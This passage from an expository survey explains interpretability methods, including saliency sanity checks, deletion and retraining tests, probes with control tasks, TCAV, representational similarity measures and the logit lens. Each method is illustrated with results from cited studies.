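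Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One dataset contained arithmetic word problems with the filler "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured what fraction of the real sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit, and CAGE improved this figure in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The gains varied widely. With one method that replaces parts of the input, the figure for a Qwen model rose from 0.20 to 0.46, while with integrated gradients on the larger Llama model it fell from 0.16 to 0.15. The measure also assumes, based on the task, that a model should rely about equally on every real sentence, though a model may not actually do so.

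Walker and Ewetz also ran deletion tests, which avoid that assumption and show smaller but more consistent improvements. They removed prompt sentences in order of attribution and tracked how quickly the original answer became less probable. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons they report for the larger models on two other datasets, by 11% on average. One of these datasets tests retrieving facts, and the other tests answering questions from long texts.

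The method discards some information to make the flow of credit readable. Setting negative scores to zero removes sentences that counted against the answer. Rescaling lets a word the model would have written after almost any prompt pass on as much credit as one that depended heavily on the preceding text. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made results worse, and they describe CAGE as an abstraction of how influence spreads, not an account of the model's internal computation.

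Other methods have since used this idea. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) mentions FlashTrace, which traces generated passages back through the reasoning to the source text. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) introduces VTRACE for models that handle both images and text. VTRACE also adds up direct and indirect influence. It scores the generated tokens as well as the prompt, multiplying each token's influence on the answer by one plus the influence it received from earlier tokens. A reasoning step that gathers evidence from many earlier tokens and passes it on therefore gets a high score.

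## Testing whether an attribution map is right

For most real networks, nobody knows which inputs a prediction depended on, so researchers can't compare an attribution map with a correct one. Instead, they check whether the map behaves as a correct one should. The easiest check is to damage the network and see whether the map changes.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the attribution map after each step. Random weights contain nothing learned from training, so if the map for a photo of a bird still shows the same bird once every layer is randomized, the map can't be explaining what the trained network had learned.

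"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorize each image's label, so they scored above 95% on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Their maps should differ from those of networks trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps no matter how many layers were random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. A crisp outline of a bird can therefore look like a good explanation for the label "bird" without depending on anything the network learned.

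For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomized several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible and the absolute values still correlated with the original ones, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image stays visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation. Without the multiplication, integrated gradients and the other methods that leave the backward pass unmodified responded to random weights.

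*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reviews three flaws in the weight test. First, randomizing from the top layer down initially leaves the lower layers intact, and their strong activations still shape the response, so even a faithful map may change little at first. Second, normalizing the maps or taking absolute values can discard information, especially the sign. Third, the usual similarity measures favour noisy methods. Two noisy maps will look dissimilar even if the noise has little to do with the weights, which makes gradient maps appear very sensitive to the network.

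Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. This narrowed the largest gap between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, mostly because the gradient methods did worse. The other repair avoids similarity measures. It randomizes the whole network at once and compares the entropy $\xi$ of the map's scores, a measure of how disordered they are, before and after:

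$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network. A faithful map should become more disordered, which makes $q$ positive. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

The repaired tests are only somewhat more reliable. Hedström and colleagues scored each test on whether it tolerates small disturbances and reacts to large ones, with 1 as the ideal score. Across their settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. In a few settings the entropy version ranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below random numbers. Every method they tested changed to some degree when the weights did, so the test is better at detecting a method that ignores the network than at ranking the others. Passing it is also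 weak evidence of accuracy, since a program that used the weights to generate random pixels would pass.

### Deleting the highest-ranked inputs

A deletion test checks whether the map ranks the right inputs highest. If it does, removing those inputs should lower the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those inputs should preserve the output (sufficiency). Edin and colleagues used a comprehensiveness test to compare GIM with other methods.

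Deletion tests are hard to interpret because they create unnatural inputs. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels, or a review with a fifth of its words missing, is unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's output may fall because the input is strange, even if the deleted parts carried no useful information.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The experimenter deletes the pixels that the attribution method ranks highest from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has been trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that those pixels held information the task needs, rather than that the altered images were unfamiliar. The test takes a lot of computation, with five training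 runs for every method at every level of deletion.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and some methods did poorly. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, whereas it fell much sooner with Grad-CAM and several others.

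This doesn't prove that integrated gradients chose the wrong pixels. Suppose an image contains two redundant clues and the original network relied on only one. A correct map highlights that clue, but a new network trained without it learns to use the other, and accuracy stays high. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) objects more generally that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so it indicates which features matter in the dataset more than which ones the original network used.

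Retraining also introduces new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is still shaped like a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is biased towards blurry maps. The CIFAR-10 experiment is consistent with this, since smoothing one method's maps brought its results level with Grad-CAM's. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so deleting a solid patch probably removes more information than deleting the same number of scattered pixels.

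### Comparing with random words

Retraining a large language model for every map would cost far too much, so researchers usually delete words and query the original model. Almost any deletion lowers its score, which makes a large drop hard to interpret. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each explanation with random sets of words of the same size. They keep the words that the explanation ranks highest, remove the rest and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

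$$R = \frac{s_{\text{kept}} - s_{\text{empty}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, and $s_{\text{empty}}$ is that score when the text is blank. The calculation is repeated for 50 random sets, and the reported win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats.

Basu and Chakraborty use the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model rates as positive with a score of 0.78. With no text, the score is 0.50. The attention weights pick out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Basu and Chakraborty remove the other words by either deleting them or replacing them with words from other texts in the dataset. Replacement keeps the length the same, and they filter out replacement words that would give away an answer.

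| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score for "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Share of the prediction retained | 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39 |
| Win rate against random sets | 92% | 68% |

The explanation is the same in both columns, but it looks much better under deletion. Even the 92% is not conclusive, because 4 of the 50 random sets did at least as well, which gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 50), or about 0.10. The sentence also has only ten different pairs of words, so this example is a weak test of the explanation and mainly illustrates the method.

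In the full experiment, Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each of four tasks, which makes 56 combinations. Two tasks were on film reviews, one was on news topics, and one was on whether one sentence follows from another. Under deletion, 18 combinations had a win rate below 50%, which is worse than random. Fourteen of those 18 used gradient scores, which often ranked an opening "a" above the adjectives. But six of the 18 were within three points of 50%, so "no better than random" describes them more fairly.

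The result sometimes depended on whether words were deleted or replaced. For a Llama 3.2 model on the sentence-pair task, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under replacement. Gradient scores had a win rate of about 83% under both, so they were slightly worse than attention under deletion and far better under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's attention did better under replacement, with 91.8% compared with 71.3% under deletion, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves very little readable text.

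Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and trusting a result more when the two agree. For attention in a Qwen model on the sentence-pair task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. Agreement is useful evidence, but both operations produce odd text, so both figures could contain the same error.

Comparing with random selections also changes the conclusions drawn from older deletion benchmarks. Basu and Chakraborty tested 120 combinations of larger models, reasoning tasks and measures, this time removing steps of the models' written reasoning. Their conclusions differed from those based on ERASER, a benchmark that uses raw scores, in 44% of cases, and in nearly all of these the ERASER result was more favourable. In one case the raw comprehensiveness was 0.95, close to the maximum, but the selected steps did better than only 19% of random selections.

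Checking whether an attribution map agrees with people can't replace these tests. On the sentence-pair task, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the top-ranked words overlapped with words human annotators had marked as reasons for the answer. Across three models, this overlap had no detectable correlation with the win rate (between −0.04 and 0.04). With about 400 examples per model, they could easily have missed a correlation below 0.14, but a strong relationship is unlikely on this task.

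### Keeping the same amount of text

A fair comparison must also keep the same amount of text for every method. Some metrics treat a word's attribution score as the probability of keeping it, so a word with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80% of random trials. In the other trials, the metric replaces the word's embedding with zeros. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off between important and unimportant words, but it favours methods that give every word a high score, because they keep more of the text.

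Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this bias on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The original sufficiency metric rated random scores at 0.132 and integrated gradients at 0.089, so the random scores appeared more faithful.

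Their correction raises all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average over the $m$ words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The ranking is the same, but the first method keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 1.07. To reach a target of $\pi = 0.5$, an average of 1.5 of the three words, the first method needs $\alpha = 1$ and the second needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which makes its scores the same as the first method's. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize the results as the area under the curve.

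After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. On comprehensiveness, several established methods still did no better than random scores. On Llama, random scores averaged 0.779, raw attention 0.768, and two methods that perturb the input 0.766 and 0.761.

Huang and Chan also introduce an attribution method called Grad-ELLM. At each layer, it scores token $i$ by

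$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's value vector, $\lambda_i$ is a weight based on how well its key matches the query, and $w_c$ is the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 on Llama and 0.520 on Mistral. The Llama lead comes entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 2.398 (the measure can exceed 1). Averaged over the other four datasets, it scored 0.550 and raw attention 0.567. On Mistral, DeepLIFT was close behind with 0.517.

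The methods tended to beat random scores only at targets above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Their metric doesn't solve the problem of unnatural inputs, since ordinary text never contains an embedding of zeros.

### Planting a known answer

Experimenters can avoid some of this ambiguity by building a task in which they know what the prediction depends on. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, did this with SMERF, a set of small black images containing up to three white objects: a letter, a large box and a small box. They chose a rule for the labels, trained a network and checked its accuracy on every combination of objects to make sure it had learned the rule. A map succeeded if more than half of its total score fell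 on the relevant objects.

Under the simplest rules, only one object mattered. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT did well on average, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not. Plain gradients had, however, passed the 2018 randomization tests. Adding irrelevant objects to the image shifted attribution away from the relevant one, even though the rule hadn't changed.

The harder rules depended on combinations of objects. One gave the label 1 only if both boxes were present, and another made the relevance of the letter depend on whether a particular box was there. Only one method, an LRP variant, succeeded on all combinations of objects for any of these rules, and it did so for just one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule the network followed. Results were worse with photographs of baseball stadiums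 in the background.

The correct attribution is easier to specify when the label depends on an object that is present than on one that is absent. If the rule requires both boxes and one is missing, its absence determines the label, but there is no object for the map to highlight. Some of SMERF's harder cases are awkward to score for this reason.

*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. They hide a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text and ask for the password at the end. After checking that the model answers correctly, they compute an attribution for "Yin" and calculate the hit ratio, which is the share of the total score that falls on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. The rest of the text should get almost none of the score.

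One study tested seven attribution methods, mainly on LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model. Even in 100-token prompts, more than half of the attribution score went to irrelevant text. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods came close to a baseline that gives every token the same score. In 10,000-token prompts, over 90% of the score could fall on irrelevant text, often on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

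These figures show that adding up the scores over a long prompt can be very misleading, but the hidden sentence may still rank high. Suppose 100 relevant tokens score 10 each and 9,900 irrelevant tokens score 1 each. The hit ratio is 1,000/10,900, or about 9%, although every relevant token ranks above every irrelevant one. Reading only the highest-scoring words would therefore reveal the password, but adding up the scores to estimate what share of the answer came from a particular document would give the wrong result.

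### What complete attributions cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some of these failures are built into the methods. Its theorem applies when users want to know what would happen if they changed one input slightly, such as whether a higher income would raise a loan applicant's chance of approval or make no difference.

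The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to tell models whose output rises with an input from models whose output falls. Specificity is the probability of recognizing a rising model, and sensitivity is the probability of recognizing a falling one, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. Someone who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for interpreting the scores can do better than guessing by this standard:

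$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A score that satisfies completeness can be positive even when raising the input would lower the output. For a model with one input, $x = 1$, and the baseline $x' = 0$, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. The function $f(x) = x$ gets a score of 1, and raising the input slightly from $x = 1$ raises its output. A function that climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1 through 1 at $x = 1$, also gets a score of 1, but raising the input slightly lowers its output.

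The reverse can also happen. A third function falls from 1 at $x = 0$ to 0.9 at $x = 0.9$ and then follows $f(x) = x$. It matches the first function near $x = 1$, but its score is 0.

The proof extends this idea to models with many inputs and relies on two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of small changes the user is asking about (a baseline distribution must at least extend beyond it). The model class must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition for most practical questions. The theorem assumes continuous inputs, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same argument to work for discrete inputs with enough possible values.

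This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open whether the scores are informative for networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

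The theorem still allows several uses of attribution. In a linear model, the scores show the effect of changing an input. The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of sufficiently small changes. Integrated gradients still divides the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the inputs, as completeness requires. But a positive score doesn't guarantee that increasing the input will increase the output.

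For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one input can move the output by at least 0.01. Five random trials would detect such an effect with a probability of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%, and with no false alarms, according to a formula from Bilodeau and colleagues. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs can act together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a comparable test for ten inputs takes roughly 20,000 runs.

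### Correlated inputs and retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, for rankings of inputs that carry much of the same information. If retraining the model can reverse the importance of two inputs, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking places one input above the other in every pair, not that scores add up.

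For the proof, suppose a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Training with one random seed produces a model that relies more on income, and another seed produces one that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is wrong for one of the models.

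Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Much of their detailed evidence comes from tree-based models on tabular data, so the figure doesn't directly apply to image or language models.

One way to reduce this instability is to retrain the model many times and average the scores. Caraker and colleagues report that with 25 or more models, the order of a pair of inputs changes less than 1% of the time, and interchangeable inputs come out tied. But the average describes what this kind of model tends to learn from the data. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the one model the lender used, so the ranking doesn't need to be stable across retraining. The theorem mainly limits people who use one model's ranking to draw conclusions about the world.

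### Training a model so that removal makes sense

Many of the problems with deletion tests arise because the network never learned what a missing input means. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose teaching it this during training. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, is that the scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, is that the intervention produces a kind of input the model encountered in training.

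Steerling-8B is trained to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens, from none to all, has been replaced with a mask token. A token's leave-one-out score is the change in the output's logit when the mask token replaces that token, so the altered text resembles the model's training data. Because the model has also seen texts with many masked tokens, an experimenter can mask large groups of words without the usual objection that the input is unlike anything in training.

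Steerling-8B also has a layer that splits each logit into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder. Madsen and colleagues report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their scaling experiments, the penalty from the concept layer did not grow with model size. The approach is of little use for existing models, although earlier work used masking during fine-tuning for the same purpose.

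Training the model with masking makes masking a valid way to test the attribution scores, but how well the scores match the results still depends on which tokens are removed together. Each score is exact for removing one token, because the method defines it as the effect of that removal. The scores may not predict the effect of removing several tokens. As in any leave-one-out test, removing one of two redundant words can have little effect even if removing both has a large one.

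## Finding what a layer encodes

An attribution map relates a network's output to its input but doesn't show the computation in between. Analysts study the activation vectors at a chosen layer to learn what information is available there. A single vector of 4,096 numbers is unreadable on its own, so they compare vectors from many inputs, relate the vectors to labels, or use another model to describe the vectors in words.

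### Training a linear probe

Take again the probe that looks for a prompt's country in the residual stream at layer 15. The analyst writes a few thousand prompts, labels each with its country, runs the model on all of them and saves the vector at the same place each time, such as the last token. A linear probe converts each saved vector $h$ into a probability for every country:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

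Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to fit the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

A probe's accuracy should be measured on prompts held back from training. If near-copies of a prompt are in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by detecting the wording, so holding back whole templates is safer. Analysts usually repeat the procedure at every layer. Picking the best layer by its test accuracy inflates the result, so they should use a third set of prompts to pick it. They should report the model, layer, position, number of examples and test accuracy, as well as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

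### Control tasks and selectivity

Even high accuracy on new prompts may reflect the probe more than the representation. If the activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. To measure how much this matters, Hewitt and Liang (2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a collection of English sentences with one of 45 parts of speech.

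They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. Every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. No knowledge of grammar helps with these labels, and the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

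| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the largest one also gets 92.8% of the meaningless control tags right, so it could have reached much of its 97.3% by identifying each word and memorizing its usual tag. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden neurons does slightly better on the control labels (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

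Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may score slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends control tasks, but others have criticized them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, which makes memorization the best strategy there. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags and would rank as the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. An alternative is to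 measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This penalizes a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this measure doesn't need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

A control is most useful when it tests for a shortcut the probe could plausibly use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes outperform this control by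 an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The dataset can inflate scores too. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) predicted properties that people associate with objects from BERT's input embeddings. On one dataset, the score was 0.25 out of a practical maximum of 0.27. It fell only to 0.23 when they replaced the objects' categories with random ones, and was still 0.10 when they shuffled all the properties. They conclude that the structure of the dataset drives such scores, but this is only partly right. The real properties scored more than twice as high as the shuffled ones. The small drop from randomizing the categories is also not surprising, because categories are just some of the dataset's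 2,526 properties.

### What probes read, and how far it transfers

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that networks represent features as directions. Researchers have found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia, political leaning in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, and refusal and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5. Probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end of the network, while the accuracy of probes for place and time levels off about halfway through.

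A probe's success can depend on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes classified discs as black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but classified them as "my disc" or "your disc" with 99% accuracy. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. If the network stores ownership relative to the player about to move, the direction that represents "black" flips every turn, and no single linear probe can detect it consistently. The low accuracy therefore didn't mean that the activations lacked the board state.

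Success on one dataset is a poor guide to success on another. GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" using vector arithmetic, but under 30% on a larger and more varied test. In GPT-J and OLMo, researchers found linear representations for pairs that often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs such as companies and their chief executives.

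Probes may also fail to read facts that a model has learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, fine-tuned Llama on biographies of invented people and trained linear probes to predict the people's attributes from the model's activations. On people left out of the probes' training, accuracy ranged from 18% for country to 38% for favourite food, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. A probe's accuracy thus applies only to the model, layer, labels and dataset it was measured on, and an analyst has to test the probe again to use it elsewhere.

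### Concept activation vectors

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) combines a probe, which shows that information is present in a layer, with a gradient, which shows what the output is sensitive to. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that labels people as doctors. A heat map might highlight a face, but it can't show whether the person being a woman affected the score. TCAV can test this if the analyst supplies example images of women.

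For the concept "striped" and the class "zebra", the analyst collects activations at one layer for striped images and for random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each zebra photo $x$, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra score $S$ with respect to the activations $h$ and takes its dot product with $v$:

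$$D(x) = \nabla_h S(x) \cdot v$$

If $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient is $(2, -1)$, then $D = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so a small step in the striped direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which $D$ is positive.

Counting signs discards the size of the effect. If $D$ is 0.01 for 80 photos and −1 for the other 20, the TCAV score is 0.8, although the average effect is about −0.19. The variant in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the values of $D$ instead.

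A high score should also be compared with the scores of random concepts. If the rest of the network were linear, the gradient would be the same for every photo, and any direction with a nonzero effect, even a meaningless one, would score exactly 0 or 1. Analysts therefore repeat the procedure with random images in place of the striped ones and use a t-test to check that the real concept scores differently. The result still depends on the choice of example images, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* presents deliberate attacks on concept-based methods. TCAV also has the same weaknesses as other gradient methods. It measures only the effect of small changes, and differentiating a raw logit is as risky here as in a saliency map.

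### Plotting activations

Probes and TCAV need a concept in advance. An analyst without one can plot the activations and look for structure. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average vector and finds the direction $v_1$ along which the activations vary most. With the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$,

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \|Xv\|^2$$

The second component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to the first, and each later component follows the same rule, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Plotting each input by its first two components gives a two-dimensional view of the activations. This projection can make points look closer together than they are, but never farther apart. The analyst can report what share of the total variance the plot retains.

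Groups that overlap in a PCA plot may still be easy to tell apart. Suppose two kinds of prompt differ by 1 unit along one direction, with almost no other variation along it, while all the prompts spread over 10 units along two other directions. The plot shows only the two wide directions, so the groups look mixed, yet a linear probe separates them perfectly. The variance along a direction does not reliably indicate whether the network uses it.

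Two popular nonlinear alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each point close to its neighbours from the full space, which often produces clear clusters. But t-SNE scales distances according to the density around each point, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size. Neither method reliably preserves the distances between far-apart clusters. With a small neighbourhood setting, both can produce clusters from random noise or break a smooth curve into separate pieces. It makes sense to treat a cluster in such a plot as a hypothesis, repeat the plot with other settings and random seeds, and then measure distances or train a probe in the original space.

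### Comparing networks

Representational similarity analysis measures how similarly two networks, or two layers, represent the same inputs. For each one, the researcher makes a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, such as cat and dog or cat and lorry. The score is the correlation between the two tables. Researchers compare tables instead of comparing the activation vectors entry by entry because the 10th neuron of one network has no particular relation to the 10th neuron of another.

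Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a closely related measure. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommended it because some older indices ignore any invertible linear transformation of the activations. With 1,000 images and 4,096 neurons, such a transformation can generally turn one network's activations into any other's, so an index that ignores it can't tell the networks apart. Linear CKA ignores only rotations, reflections and overall scale. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column centred on zero, then

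$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably matches corresponding layers in networks that started training from different random weights.

Directions with large variance dominate the CKA score. Suppose network $X$ represents two unrelated yes-or-no properties of four images, with values $u = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $w = (1, -1, 1, -1)$. Network $Y$ represents $u$ at the same strength and $w$ at a tenth of it. Their CKA is 0.714. If $Y$ no longer represents $w$, CKA falls only to 0.707, even though a probe that could read $w$ perfectly from $Y$ before can't read it at all now.

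CKA can also underestimate similarity. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three tasks. The CKA scores grouped the networks by architecture even when they had learned the same task. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) treats this sensitivity to architecture as a known failure and warns that CKA may underrate the similarity of two layers of different types, so in such cases it discusses only how the scores vary. For example, a CKA of 0.4 between networks with different architectures is hard to interpret without scores from other pairs.

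### The logit lens

A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it early, to the residual stream $h^{(l)}$ after layer $l$:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\, W_U\big)$$

For "The capital of France is", an analyst using the logit lens might see "Paris" rise to the top of the list of predicted tokens at layer 20 and stay there. The method takes no training and shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. However, middle layers may hold information in directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode, so a list of nonsense tokens doesn't mean the layer is empty. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. Both methods can express a vector's contents only as a list of single tokens, so they work much better for "Paris" than for an idea like "the user seems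 to be joking".

### Models trained to answer questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to describe activations in full sentences. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and a placeholder token for each activation vector. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the vector $v$ to the stream $h$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

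$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The oracle then writes an answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. The tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, making yes-or-no classifications, and predicting the words before or after an activation.

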